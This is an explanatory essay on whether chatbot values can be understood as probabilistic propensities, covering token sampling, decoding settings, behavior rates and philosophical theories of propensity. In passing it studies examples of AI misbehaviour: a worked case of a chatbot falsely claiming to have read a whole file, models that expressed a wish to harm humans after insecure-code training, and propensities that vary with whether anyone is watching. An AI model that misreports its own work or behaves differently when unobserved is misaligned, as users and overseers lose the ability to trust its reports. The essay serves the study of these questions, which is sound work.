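# Values as Probabilistic Propensities in Language Models That Sample Their Outputs

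## How a language model's output is sampled

A large language model is a computer program that predicts how a passage of text will continue. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini use these models to write their replies one piece of text at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece, and a separate procedure picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same model can therefore answer the same question truthfully most of the time and falsely now and then.

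People often describe chatbots in terms of character, which fits awkwardly with the fact that their output is sampled. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) quotes from Anthropic's standing instructions for its model Claude Opus 4, which include the words "Claude cares about people's well-being". A claim that a system holds a certain value is a value attribution. One proposal for giving such claims a definite meaning is to treat values as propensities. A propensity is a standing tendency of a system or set-up to produce an outcome with a certain probability. "This chatbot values honesty" would then be a statement about how likely the chatbot is to reply honestly. Judging the proposal requires knowing where those probabilities come from.

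### From scores to probabilities

Language models handle text in tokens, which are whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The set of tokens is finite, and *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation* (Herbold and Lemmerich, 2026) gives the size of OpenAI's set as 199,997. The context is everything the model receives before it replies, including the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the conversation so far, and any documents or tool results.

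From the context the model computes one score for each token in its vocabulary. The scores, called logits, can be any real numbers, positive or negative. A formula called the softmax turns them into probabilities. If uᵢ is the score of token i, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(uᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Jurafsky and Martin work this through for the context "So long and thanks for" with a toy vocabulary of four words. The scores 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The full list of such probabilities is the next-token distribution.

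Under this formula, the ratio of two tokens' probabilities depends only on the difference between their scores, since pₐ/p_b = exp(uₐ − u_b). No token gets a probability of exactly zero, because the exponential of any number is positive. *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) points out that even a token that would make the sentence nonsensical keeps a small probability.

Strictly speaking, the model only computes this distribution. *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (Shanahan, 2024) describes the bare model as a function that takes a sequence of tokens and returns probabilities for the next one, and that does nothing until someone embeds it in a larger system. A chatbot adds an inner loop, which draws tokens one at a time to build a reply, and an outer loop, which alternates between the user's messages and the chatbot's replies.

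### Decoding rules

The decoding rule picks a token from the next-token distribution. In its simplest form, each token's chance of selection equals its probability. The software can do this by dividing the line from 0 to 1 into segments, one per token, each as long as that token's probability. It then generates a random number between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose segment contains it. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04, in that order, a random number of 0.42 gives the first token and 0.93 gives the second. The software adds the chosen token to the context, the model computes a new distribution, and the process repeats until the software picks a special token that marks the end of the reply.

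The random numbers come from an algorithm that starts from a number called the seed. Running the same software with the same seed, context and settings gives the same numbers and so, in principle, the same reply. Fixing the seed does not change the probabilities, and repeating the same draw gives no further information about them.

Greedy decoding uses no random numbers and always takes the most probable token, which in the textbook example is "all" every time. In theory, the same context therefore always produces the same output, but in practice repeated runs can differ. Jurafsky and Martin note that greedy text tends to be generic and repetitive, whereas plain sampling regularly picks strange tokens. Each odd token is very improbable, but there are so many of them that one is chosen fairly often. Most other decoding rules are meant to fall between these two.

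Temperature is the commonest of these. The software divides every score by a number T before applying the softmax:

pᵢ(T) = exp(uᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/T)

At T = 1 the distribution is unchanged. Temperatures below 1 widen the gaps between scores and concentrate probability on the most likely token, while temperatures above 1 shrink the gaps and flatten the distribution. In the four-word example, the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59 at a temperature of 0.5 and to 0.95 at 0.1, while at 10 the four words have probabilities between 0.23 and 0.27. As T approaches zero, the most likely token's probability approaches 1, so greedy decoding is also called temperature 0, although the formula is undefined there because it divides by T.

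Temperature changes the odds between options without changing the scores that the model computes. Dividing two options' scores by the temperature T divides the difference between them by T, which raises the odds to the power 1/T. Suppose that, at temperature 1, option A has a probability of 90% and option B has 10%, so the odds are 9 to 1. A temperature of 0.5 squares the odds to 81 to 1, and A's probability rises to 81/82, or about 98.8%. A temperature of 2 takes the square root, 3 to 1, and A's probability falls to 75%. In a thousand draws, B would turn up about 12 times at temperature 0.5, 100 times at temperature 1 and 250 times at temperature 2.

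Temperature changes the probabilities of tokens but leaves all of them possible, while top-k and top-p sampling rule some out. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, sets the probabilities of all others to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1. A fixed k works badly in some contexts, because a small k makes the text bland when dozens of words would serve equally well, and a large k lets in poor candidates when only one or two words make sense. Rescaling also makes those poor candidates slightly more probable than they were before. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, to deal with this. Top-p sampling draws only from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, so the number of candidates varies with the distribution.

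Take again three tokens at 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04, with p set at 0.9. The first token reaches the threshold alone. The other two drop to zero, and the first rises to 1. An outcome that plain sampling would produce about once in 25 draws can no longer occur. With p at 0.95 the set needs the second token as well, and the two survivors have probabilities of 0.9375 and 0.0625. (The first case sits exactly on the boundary. Some definitions require the total to exceed p, and software that follows them would keep the second token there too.)

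When software combines these settings, their order matters. If it applies a temperature of 2 first, the same three tokens have probabilities of about 0.68, 0.18 and 0.14. The first two now add up to only 0.86, so top-p sampling at 0.9 keeps all three, and the token it previously excluded is chosen about one time in seven.

People testing a model from outside the company cannot always choose these settings, and must then use the company's decoding rule. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes an error message from a model that rejects a temperature of 0.1 and accepts only the default of 1. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, lists temperature, top-p and top-k among the settings that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 no longer supports.

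### The probability of a whole reply

A reply is a chain of draws, and each draw depends on those before it. Its probability is the product of the probabilities along the chain. For a context x and a reply made of the tokens y₁ to yₙ,

P(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

By the chain rule, the probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on the prompt and the tokens before it. Herbold and Lemmerich represent the possible replies as a tree. The root is the empty reply, each branch is a possible next token labelled with its probability, and a finished reply is a path from the root to an end. An early draw can greatly affect the rest of the reply, because "Yes" as a first word leads to a different part of the tree than "No", and every later distribution depends on that word.

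The probability of an exact reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it is usually tiny for a long reply. If each of 200 tokens had a probability of 0.9, that exact reply would come up about seven times in ten billion samples. The probability of one particular wording is rarely of interest, because someone who wants to know whether a chatbot lies, for example, does not care how it phrases the lie.

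### The behavior rate

The useful quantity groups replies by what they amount to. It needs a judge, some procedure that reads a reply and decides whether it counts as the behavior in question. The judge may be a person with written criteria, a simple search for a keyword, or a second language model. The behavior rate is then the total probability of all the replies that the judge would count:

behavior rate = Σ P(y | x), summed over every reply y that the judge counts

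*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a nearly identical quantity, "elicitation probability", as the chance that a sampled response to a given query shows a specified behavior.

An invented example illustrates the sum. A user asks a chatbot whether it has read a whole file, but the chatbot received only the first half. For each possible first token of the reply, the table shows how often it occurs and how often the reply then makes a false claim. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume that one further draw determines whether the reply is true or false.

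| First token | Probability | Chance of a false claim after it | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| I | 0.06 | 0.10 ("I have read all of it") | 0.006 |
| Yes | 0.04 | 0.60 ("Yes, all of it") | 0.024 |

The contributions add up to 0.03, so the behavior rate for a false claim is 3%, and the chatbot tells the truth in 97% of its replies.

That figure holds for plain sampling at temperature 1. Greedy decoding always starts with "No" and never produces the false claim, and top-p sampling at 0.9 gives the same result. A temperature of 0.5, applied at both draws, lowers the rate to about 0.14%, and a temperature of 2 raises it to about 12%. The square-root rule would have predicted 15% at temperature 2, but it holds for a choice between two tokens and not for groups of replies, because temperature is applied separately at every branch of the tree. Over longer replies, changing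 the settings can even reverse which behavior is more common. Herbold and Lemmerich write that choosing a temperature in effect means using a different language model.

A behavior rate therefore describes a particular system, including its decoding rule, in a particular context. Changing the wording of the question also changes the distribution, so a rate taken over many wordings is an average of many behavior rates. The judge can add randomness too. A language model that samples its verdicts may count the same reply as false on one reading and true on the next, so each reply contributes its probability multiplied by the probability that the judge counts it as the behavior.

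Nobody can compute the full sum for a real model. With OpenAI's vocabulary, there are about 40 billion possible sequences of just two tokens. Researchers instead estimate the rate by submitting the same context many times and taking the fraction of replies that the judge counts. This estimate varies by chance. If the true rate is 3%, a hundred samples will almost always contain between zero and six false replies, and ten samples will contain none about three times in four.

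In ordinary speech, a person's values are what they consider important and act on, even when that means giving something up. A disposition is a stable tendency to behave a certain way in certain circumstances, as a glass is disposed to break when it falls. The idea of a disposition applies fairly easily to language models. Shanahan himself, explaining what people loosely mean by a chatbot's beliefs, writes that a model's weights (the numbers fixed by training) predispose it to emit one string of text when it receives another. The idea of values is harder to apply. If someone asks the chatbot the question about the file 100 times, changing nothing, and gets 97 true answers and three false ones, it is unclear what the chatbot values.

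## What philosophers mean by a propensity

The technical sense of "propensity" comes from Karl Popper, a philosopher of science who proposed the propensity interpretation of probability in the 1950s and stated it most famously in a 1959 paper. An interpretation of probability is an account of what makes a statement such as "the probability of a six is 1/6" true. Popper wanted an account that would apply to a single event, such as the next throw of a die, because he thought quantum physics required one. We need such an account for chatbots too, because a user who asks whether a chatbot is honest usually wants to know about its next reply, while "97 true answers out of 100" describes a batch of replies.

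### Popper's loaded die

Popper had earlier defended the frequency interpretation, under which the probability of a six is the proportion of sixes in a very long, perhaps infinite, sequence of throws. On this view, a single throw has a probability only as a member of some sequence. In *Realism and the Aim of Science* (1983), which he mostly wrote in the 1950s, Popper gives an example that he considered decisive against the frequency interpretation.

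Long trials have shown that a loaded die lands on six a quarter of the time. Someone throws it repeatedly but swaps in a fair die for two or three of the throws. The frequency interpretation gives each of those throws a 1/4 probability of landing on six, because they belong to a sequence in which the frequency of sixes is 1/4, but the probability with a fair die is 1/6. The fair throws barely change the sequence's frequency, since three of them among 100,000 lower the expected number of sixes from 25,000 to 24,999.75.

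A frequency theorist can answer that a proper sequence contains only throws made under the same conditions. Popper replied that this amendment looks slight but amounts to adopting the propensity interpretation, because it makes probability depend on the conditions that produce the outcomes. Those conditions exist on every throw, even one that nobody repeats. They also exist when nobody throws, so a die in a drawer still has a 1/6 probability of landing on six if thrown.

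The same problem arises with a chatbot's logs. Suppose that 3% of a million logged replies contain a false claim, and that all but three of the replies responded to one question. The 3% figure is then wrong for the other three, because their probability of containing a false claim depends on the contexts in which they were generated.

### Long-run and single-case theories

Popper left it unclear what a propensity is a tendency to do. Rosenthal (2006), in *Karl Popper's Propensity Interpretation of Probability*, finds two answers in Popper's papers from the 1950s, sometimes in the same paper. One is that an experimental arrangement tends to produce certain frequencies over many repetitions, and the other is that it tends to produce a certain outcome on a single trial. Later philosophers developed these answers into separate theories.

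Donald Gillies defended a long-run theory in his book *Philosophical Theories of Probability* (2000). Eagle (2004), in *Twenty-One Arguments Against Propensity Analyses of Probability*, defines the long-run view as follows. An outcome A has probability p if the kind of set-up that can produce A has a disposition to produce it with a relative frequency of p over a long run of trials. Eagle takes the long run to be infinite, so that

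P(A) = lim (n → ∞) of (number of A's in the first n trials) / n

The frequency here is the one that would appear over infinitely many trials, which nobody can run. Gillies ties propensities to repeatable conditions and requires the repetitions to be independent. He doubts that most single events have fully objective probabilities, because one event belongs to many repeatable kinds. A man who smokes and swims regularly has one probability of dying this year as a smoker and another as a swimmer, and nothing makes either figure the correct one for him. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

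In Ronald Giere's 1973 single-case theory, a propensity is the strength of a particular set-up's tendency to produce an outcome on a particular trial. Frequencies are evidence for that strength but do not define it. Popper moved toward this view in his last writings. Hugh Mellor's 1971 theory also concerns the single trial, but in it a propensity is a property of the set-up that justifies a certain distribution of belief over the possible outcomes. A fair die, for example, justifies a degree of belief of 1/6 in each face.

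Single-case theories avoid having to choose between the smoker and the swimmer by assigning a probability to each trial in all its detail. But as Colin Howson pointed out in 1984, such a probability does not generalize, because the theory gives no rule for deciding which other trials share it.

Language models suit the long-run theory unusually well. Software can repeat a context token for token, which nobody can do with a man's life, and separate requests are independent as long as the system carries nothing over between them. Howson's difficulty remains, because a 3% behavior rate for one exact question about one file does not establish the rate for the same question about another file, even though the word "honesty" covers both. Some researchers therefore define an AI system's propensity by a response curve, which shows how the rate of a behavior changes as some feature of the context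 varies.

### Sure-fire and probabilistic dispositions

Most everyday dispositions are sure-fire. Rosenthal quotes the philosopher David Lewis's definition, which says that a thing is disposed to give a certain response to a stimulus if and only if it would give that response if it underwent the stimulus. Sugar is soluble because it would dissolve if someone put it in water, and a glass is fragile because it would break if someone struck it. A fair coin has no such disposition to land heads when tossed, because about half of its tosses come up tails.

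According to Mauricio Suárez, a sure-fire disposition shows itself in a definite outcome, whereas a propensity shows itself in probabilities for several possible outcomes. The coin's propensity shows itself as a probability of 1/2 for heads on each toss. A radium atom's propensity shows itself as a probability of decaying within a given period, and nothing about the atom determines when it will decay.

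Some theories make a propensity a sure-fire disposition by changing what counts as its display. Eagle notes that a long-run propensity is sure-fire because it always yields the right frequency if the trials go on long enough. Mellor's is sure-fire too, because every single trial displays the whole distribution. Only Giere's theory allows a propensity to go undisplayed even when every relevant condition is in place.

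Eagle finds Mellor's version hard to understand, because a throw of a die shows one face, and it is not obvious how one face could display a distribution over six. A language model fits Mellor's description better than a die does. Given a context, the model computes the full next-token distribution before the decoding rule picks a token, and the software can print that distribution. In theory the same context always gives the same distribution, just as striking the glass always breaks it. Chance enters afterwards, when the software draws a token.

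The fit is only partial. The display covers the next token, but the chance that a whole reply will contain a lie is never in the computer's memory. Mellor also required that nothing settle the outcome in advance, and ordinary sampling software does not meet that condition, for reasons given below under determinism.

### The object or the whole arrangement

Philosophers have disagreed about what a propensity belongs to. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, writing in 1910, held that a die's propensity belongs to the die itself, as a "would-be" that he compared to a person's habit. Popper instead attached it to the entire experimental arrangement. Eagle does the same in describing the dispositional view, on which the propensity belongs to the die, the thrower and the surface together. Philosophers usually call such a complete, repeatable arrangement a chance set-up.

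Physics gives good support to Popper's position that a propensity belongs to the whole experimental arrangement. A die weighted with lead on one side favors the opposite face only because gravity pulls on the lead, so the same die would lose its bias in a space station. Mellor ascribed a bias to the coin, but in Eagle's account of his view, that bias can depend on something outside the coin, such as an irregular magnetic field around the tossing device.

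If a propensity belongs to an arrangement, it is hard to say where the arrangement stops. A coin toss depends on the hand, the air and the table. It also depends on the absence of interference, so Eagle asks whether the arrangement includes a machine that could have crushed the coin in mid-air but did not. He sees no natural way to exclude it. Popper, in his later work, seems to have accepted this and assigned propensities to the state of the whole universe. That avoids an arbitrary boundary, but no one could repeat a state of the whole universe.

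The boundary is easier to draw for a chatbot, because its output is calculated from a finite list of inputs: the weights, the context, the decoding rule with its temperature, and the random numbers. A behavior rate is therefore a property of what Popper called an arrangement.

Value attributions look much more like Peirce's habits. Somebody who calls a chatbot honest is describing the chatbot itself, and would be surprised to learn that the description holds at only one temperature. To get from a rate to a value attribution, one has to show that some of the tendency stays with the model when the rest of the arrangement, such as the temperature, changes. Physicists do this with the loaded die, because the position of the lead explains its behavior on Earth, on the Moon and in orbit. The definition of a propensity does not guarantee that a similar explanation exists for a chatbot.

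### Humphreys' paradox

In 1985 Paul Humphreys argued that propensities cannot be probabilities. If there is a probability of a fever given the flu, there is also a probability of the flu given a fever, and Bayes' theorem connects them. Propensities resemble causes and seem to run only one way, since the flu tends to produce a fever but a fever does not tend to produce the flu.

In Humphreys' example, a source emits photons, the particles of light, toward a half-silvered mirror, which lets some through and stops others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a photon has a propensity of 0.8 to hit the mirror, and one that hits has a propensity of 0.5 to pass through. A photon that misses cannot pass through. Of 1,000 photons, about 800 would hit the mirror and about 400 of those would pass through.

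What is the probability that a photon hit the mirror, given that it passed through? By Bayes' theorem,

P(hit | passed) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.2) = 1

which is plainly right, since every photon that passed must have hit the mirror first. Now read the same expression as a propensity. Passing through comes after hitting, and a later event cannot influence an earlier one. Whatever the photon does afterwards, then, its propensity to hit the mirror stays at 0.8. The two readings give 1 and 0.8 for the same quantity.

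The conflict also affects other quantities, such as the probability that a photon both hits and passes. This probability should be the same whichever event one starts from. But starting with the hit gives 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, while starting with the passage, and using 0.8 as the propensity to have hit, gives 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32.

Several philosophers have replied by assigning every propensity to the original arrangement at the moment of emission. The source and mirror then have a propensity of 0.4 to produce a photon that hits and passes, 0.4 for one that hits and stops, and 0.2 for one that misses. "Hit, given passed" is just a ratio, 0.4 divided by 0.4, and nothing acts backwards in time. Eagle grants that this removes the contradiction, but objects that it gives up the idea that a propensity is a direct cause linking one state to the next, and leaves little more than a redescription of the probability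 calculus.

Suárez avoids this problem differently in *Propensities and pragmatism*, by rejecting the claim that propensities are probabilities, which he calls the identity thesis. On his view, which goes back to Peirce, propensities are dispositions that give rise to probabilities, so not every probability needs its own propensity. For example, flu can produce fever at a certain rate without fever having any tendency to produce flu.

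Both replies apply to a language model, but how far they go depends on whether we consider one context or many. In the earlier example, which involves a single context, the chatbot made a false claim about the file in 3% of its replies, and 2.4% of its replies both began with "Yes" and made the false claim. Given a false claim, the probability that the reply began with "Yes" is therefore 0.024 / 0.03, or 80%. The false claim did not cause the first word. The 80% is a ratio of two probabilities that belong to the same arrangement, like the photon's 0.4 divided by 0.4.

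Inferring the context from a reply also requires knowing how often each context arises, because the model gives only P(reply | context). Suppose a user sees the reply "Yes, all of it" and wonders whether the chatbot received the whole file. Suppose also that the chatbot claims to have read everything in 95% of replies when it has the full file, and in 3% when it has only half. With the same model, the probability that this upload was cut off is about 1 in 3,100 if one upload in a hundred gets cut off, and about 1 in 33 if half do.

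Calculating the probability of a context given a reply requires a distribution over contexts from outside the model, so that probability is not a propensity of the chatbot. A language model can assign a probability to the text of a prompt, but this measures how likely the model would be to write the prompt, which is a poor guide to how often people send it.

### Whether the word explains anything

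Popper expected frequency theorists to object that the word "propensity" adds only a metaphor of urges and tendencies to the observed frequencies. He replied that physicists once faced the same complaint about forces, which nobody sees, but which they introduced to explain the accelerations they do see. He argued that propensities are likewise unobservable properties of an experimental arrangement that explain the observed frequencies, and that the idea is justified if it proves useful in physics.

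Eagle is unconvinced, and compares this use of "propensity" to "dormitive virtue", the old joke explanation of why a drug sends people to sleep. Giving the name "propensity" to whatever property lies behind the frequencies doesn't explain what that property is. He adds that a frequency theorist could consistently accept the name, since some property lies behind every statement of probability. We can at least calculate the value of a force from the measured acceleration of a known mass, but in Giere's theory a propensity could have any value and still be compatible with the frequencies that actually occurred.

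Rosenthal's version of the charge is more exact. We understand a sugar lump's solubility because we understand its display, which is dissolving, so he asks what the display of a propensity is. If the display of a fair die's propensity to land on six is a long-run frequency of 1/6, the account is strictly false, because the die can land on six every time. Ten sixes in a row are exactly as probable as any other particular sequence of ten throws, at about 1 in 60 million. One can say instead that frequencies near 1/6 are highly probable, but that explains probability in terms of probability. Rosenthal finds the same circularity in the comparison of propensities with forces and in Popper's talk of weighted possibilities.

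Rosenthal sees two ways to keep the concept of propensity. One is to treat it as a basic notion that nobody can define in simpler terms, which leaves unexplained why propensities obey the laws of probability. The other, due to Mellor and Lewis, starts from rational belief. On this view, a coin's 0.32 chance of heads is whatever makes 0.32 the right degree of confidence in heads. Rosenthal thinks this approach is more promising but still strange, because it is unclear how something in the physical world could determine what people ought to believe.

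Much of this does not apply to a language model, because its token probabilities do not come from observed frequencies. The textbook model that gave "all" a probability of 0.44 computed that number before anyone drew a token. The number can be tested. In 1,000 draws at temperature 1, "all" should come up about 440 times, and a count below 390 or above 490 would be strong evidence of a fault in the software. The softmax also guarantees that the model's numbers obey the laws of probability.

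Rosenthal's circle does not quite disappear, though. Under greedy decoding, the same list of numbers leads to "all" every time. The 0.44 in that list becomes a chance only when the software picks a random number that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and "equally likely" is itself a statement about probability. The model lets us explain why the chance is 0.44 and not 0.6, but not what a chance is.

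The position is weaker for whole replies. In practice the 3% comes from counting samples, and calling it "a 3% propensity to make a false claim" adds only the assumption that further samples would resemble those already taken.

The emptiness charge also has a form that matters more for value attributions. If "this chatbot values honesty" means that 97% of its replies to one question are true, the value cannot explain the 97%, just as opium's "dormitive virtue" cannot explain why it causes sleep. The statement gains content if it yields predictions about contexts that nobody has sampled yet, such as that the chatbot will also admit when it has read only part of a contract or medical record. Because these predictions could be wrong, the statement then does more than rename the 97%.

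### Chance when the outcome is fixed

The third objection is that the laws of nature might settle every event in advance. The exact state of the hand, the air and the coin would then determine how the coin lands, and a chance of 1/2 would seem to reflect only the observer's ignorance. Schaffer (2007), in *Deterministic Chance?*, argues that the only chances in a deterministic world are 0 and 1. He holds that chance must connect in the right way with rational belief, possibility, time, laws and causes, among other things, and that no chance strictly between 0 and 1 can meet all these requirements when the outcome is already settled.

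Many propensity theorists agree with him on this point. Mellor made real indeterminism a condition of having a propensity. Giere treated probabilities for coins and dice as useful fictions, and Popper avoided the difficulty by holding that large-scale events are not deterministic either. Eagle considers this a serious defect of their theories. Ordinary speakers talk of a coin's chances without having any view about determinism, and classical statistical mechanics, the physics of heat and gases, uses probabilities while assuming that the underlying laws are deterministic.

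Glynn (2010), in *Deterministic Chance*, answers Schaffer by arguing that sciences other than fundamental physics have probabilistic laws, and would have them even in a deterministic world. He counts the probabilities in those laws as real chances because they play the role philosophers expect of chance. *Deterministic Chance* makes chance relative to a level of description, which explains how an event can have a chance of 1/2 when deeper laws already settle it. For example, a coin toss has a 1/2 chance of heads when described only as a coin toss, but a chance of 0 or 1 when described down to the last particle.

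The dispute is concrete for a chatbot because its random numbers usually come from a deterministic algorithm. Someone who knows the seed can calculate those numbers in advance and, in principle, the whole reply. With the seed fixed, the chance of a false claim about the file is therefore either 0 or 1.

The 3% reappears when the seed varies. Suppose the software accepts about 4.3 billion (2³²) seeds. A behavior rate of 3% then means that roughly 129 million of them lead to a false claim. This is a fact about the program, whether or not the universe is deterministic. To treat the 3% as a probability, we must also assume that the system picks its seeds without favoring any of them. Glynn's levels fit this case well. The probability of a false claim is 3% when we describe the system by its model, context and decoding rule, and it becomes 0 or 1 when we add the seed to the description.

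On Schaffer's view, the 3% would measure only the user's ignorance of the seed. A user could accept that and still rely on the figure, because the seed is normally hidden and has nothing to do with the question. Unless the seed came from a truly random physical process, Mellor would deny that the system has a propensity, and Giere would allow one only as a fiction. The long-run theory requires only conditions that produce stable frequencies when repeated, which a chatbot with a varying seed provides.

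## Rival readings of a spread of answers

A user tells a chatbot that her friend left work early and that their manager wants to know whether the friend was there all afternoon. She asks whether to tell the truth or cover for her friend. Suppose that, over thousands of samples with identical settings, 70% of the replies advise telling the truth (the honest replies) and 30% advise covering (the loyal replies). Because the replies are only advice, they show at most how the chatbot ranks honesty against loyalty, not whether it is truthful itself. People who agree on these figures can still disagree about what they reveal.

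### The rate as the value

On one account, the chatbot ranks honesty above loyalty to a certain degree, and the rate at which it does so measures that degree. Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026) develop this idea carefully in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*. They offer no theory of values as such, but they treat honesty as a propensity and define propensities as dispositions.

They borrow three requirements from philosophers. A disposition needs a causal basis, so that properties of the system and of its context jointly produce the behavior. It comes in degrees. And it allows comparison, so that one system can be more honest than another even if nobody has tested both in the same contexts. They then write the disposition as

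p(v | π, θ)

where v is the behavior, π stands for the relevant features of the context, and θ for the hidden properties of the system. Capabilities and propensities share this formula. A capability varies with the demands of a task, such as the number of digits in a sum, and a propensity varies with incentives, such as whether the user seems vulnerable or whether anyone is watching. A researcher who holds the system fixed and varies π obtains a response curve, which Voudouris and colleagues call the "empirical signature" of the disposition.

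On this account, the 70% is a single point on a curve. Voudouris and colleagues compare an average score to measuring the temperature of a cup of tea without a theory of heat. Someone dips several tubes of unknown liquids, a piece of chocolate and two people's hands into the tea, finds that five of the eight indicators react, and concludes that the tea has a temperature of 62.5%. The number tends to rise with the heat of the tea, but it also depends on which indicators happened to be available. An honesty score averaged over a convenient set of dilemmas likewise depends on which dilemmas are in the set.

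Voudouris and colleagues offer a toy example, without data, about honest answers under social or instrumental pressure. Oddly, the behavior they would count is giving disallowed practical advice, which is closer to rule-breaking than to lying. They suppose that three things influence it: how strongly the user justifies the request on moral grounds, how urgent or vulnerable the user's situation seems, and whether there are signs of oversight. Researchers would define a scale for each before testing, vary them within ethical limits, and map how the rate of the behavior changes. They add that too much honesty can also be unsafe, so the curve for a propensity need not rise or fall steadily.

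Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, turn that last point into a formula. They place a system at a fixed position θ on a scale from about −3 to 3, and give each question a band, from l to u, within which a system tends to answer well. The probability of a good answer is

P = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shape, a sets how sharply the hill-shaped curve falls at the ends of the band, and A scales its peak to 1. In the example, a system must choose between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option is worth the most on average, at $15. A reckless system takes the 1% chance of $500 and an overcautious one takes the certain $10, so the band runs from −3 to 1.

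A single success rate is not enough to locate a system on such a hill. With a starting slope of 1 and their standard adjustment of a for the width of the band, a 70% success rate on this question is equally consistent with a position of about 0.6, which is slightly too cautious, and one of about −2.6, which is close to reckless. Telling the two apart requires further questions with other bands.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues had GPT-4.1 set the bands from written criteria before they tested anything. This avoids a circularity that Voudouris and colleagues criticize, in which a question counts as hard because systems fail it. They then used instructions to push six families of models in either direction on four traits, including risk aversion and answering questions one knows nothing about. A model's position on a trait, estimated from one set of questions, predicted its behavior on other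 tasks. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) builds on the same measurement model and also uses system prompts to move a language model along the scale. The results support the view that tendencies can be measured and generalize, though none of the four traits is a moral value such as honesty.

### A fixed preference with slips

A more ordinary reaction is that the chatbot simply prefers honesty and that the loyal replies are mistakes. A person who prefers tea sometimes presses the coffee button. (Economists use random utility models to put this idea in formal terms.)

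The tea drinker slipped when her finger missed the button for the drink she preferred, but a slip by the chatbot has no obvious source. If the first token decides the chatbot's reply, the 30% was already in the next-token distribution.

Greedy decoding, which a defender of this reading might use to expose the underlying preference, cannot distinguish a strong preference from a slight one. It would give the honest reply every time even if that reply had a probability of only 51%.

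Slips are more plausible in longer replies, where sampling may pick an odd word early on and the rest of the text then follows from it. Lowering the temperature should make such slips rarer. But even in long replies, a deviation that occurs 30% of the time is hard to explain as an accident, though a deviation that occurs once in a million replies might be one.

### A mixture of characters

On another view, the model has learned to continue text in the manner of many characters, and each sample continues it as one of them, so the model has no single ranking of honesty and loyalty. This idea draws heavily on *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023), which builds on an online essay by a writer known as Janus.

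They explain it with the game of twenty questions. A chatbot agrees to think of an object, and the player asks yes-or-no questions about it. When the player gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits all its earlier answers. If the player regenerates that reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well. This could not happen if the chatbot had fixed on an object at the start. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026) describes a web application that lets students see this by playing a reduced version of the game.

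Shanahan and colleagues think that a chatbot's character works the same way. The model maintains a distribution over all the characters that fit the conversation so far, instead of committing to one in advance, and each new line of text rules some of them out. They compare the model to an improvising performer rather than an actor who has studied a part.

In symbols, the behavior rate becomes a weighted average:

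behavior rate = Σ P(character | context) × P(behavior | context, character)

*R²A* (2026), which presents a method for steering a model's persona, uses an equation of this form and notes that the equation does not require separate parts inside the model for selecting a character and for acting it out. Our 70% could come from always-honest characters with a weight of 0.7 and always-loyal characters with a weight of 0.3. It could equally come from two kinds of character with a weight of 0.5 each, one giving the honest reply 90% of the time and the other 50%.

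The role-play account originally described base models, which have only been trained to predict text. Shanahan and colleagues said it was unclear how later training affected their picture. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) applies a similar idea to current chatbots. It proposes that learning to predict text teaches a model to simulate many personas, and that later training refines one of them, called the Assistant.

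Marks and colleagues cite cases in which narrow training has broad effects. Models trained to write insecure code in reply to ordinary programming requests have later expressed a desire to harm humans, but the effect disappears if the training requests explicitly ask for insecure code. The researchers explain that someone who inserts flaws unasked is probably malicious or careless, while someone who does so on request is only following instructions, so the two sets of examples teach the model different things about who the Assistant is. This fits the idea that training changes a character as a whole, but the researchers are unsure how much of a chatbot's behavior their account covers.

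*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) allows a persona to write formally at work and casually with friends, but requires its values to be consistent, so that persona and situation together predict behavior. By that definition, opposite advice in an identical context suggests either that more than one persona is producing the answers or that the persona has no settled ranking of the two values.

Under the mixture reading, the 70% describes a population of characters, each of which may be fully committed to honesty or to loyalty. Shanahan and colleagues deny that the underlying simulator has any preferences of its own. Marks and colleagues similarly think it is sensible to speak of the Assistant's values but risky to speak of the model's.

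### A close call

The two options may also be nearly equal in value. People who hardly care which of two restaurants they go to may still choose one of them 70% of the time, so choosing an option that often need not reflect a deep commitment to it.

Uncertainty can produce the same split. The user did not mention why her friend left or what the manager will do about it. Researchers could add such details, for example that the friend went to collect a sick child, or that a colleague will take the blame for her absence. If almost all the replies are loyal in the first version and honest in the second, the original split came from missing information. If they stay near 70/30 whatever the details, the split needs another explanation.

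The spread might instead reflect uncertainty about which option is right. A person who is 70% confident that honesty is right would normally recommend honesty every time, because it is her best guess. A model with the same confidence, sampled at temperature 1, can give three users in ten the advice it rates as less likely to be correct.

Shanahan and colleagues propose using variation between samples to distinguish kinds of false statement. Regenerated replies differ widely in meaning when a chatbot makes something up, but hardly at all when it repeats outdated information, such as the wrong football world champion. By analogy, a chatbot that gives opposite advice when its reply is regenerated looks more like it is improvising than expressing a settled view.

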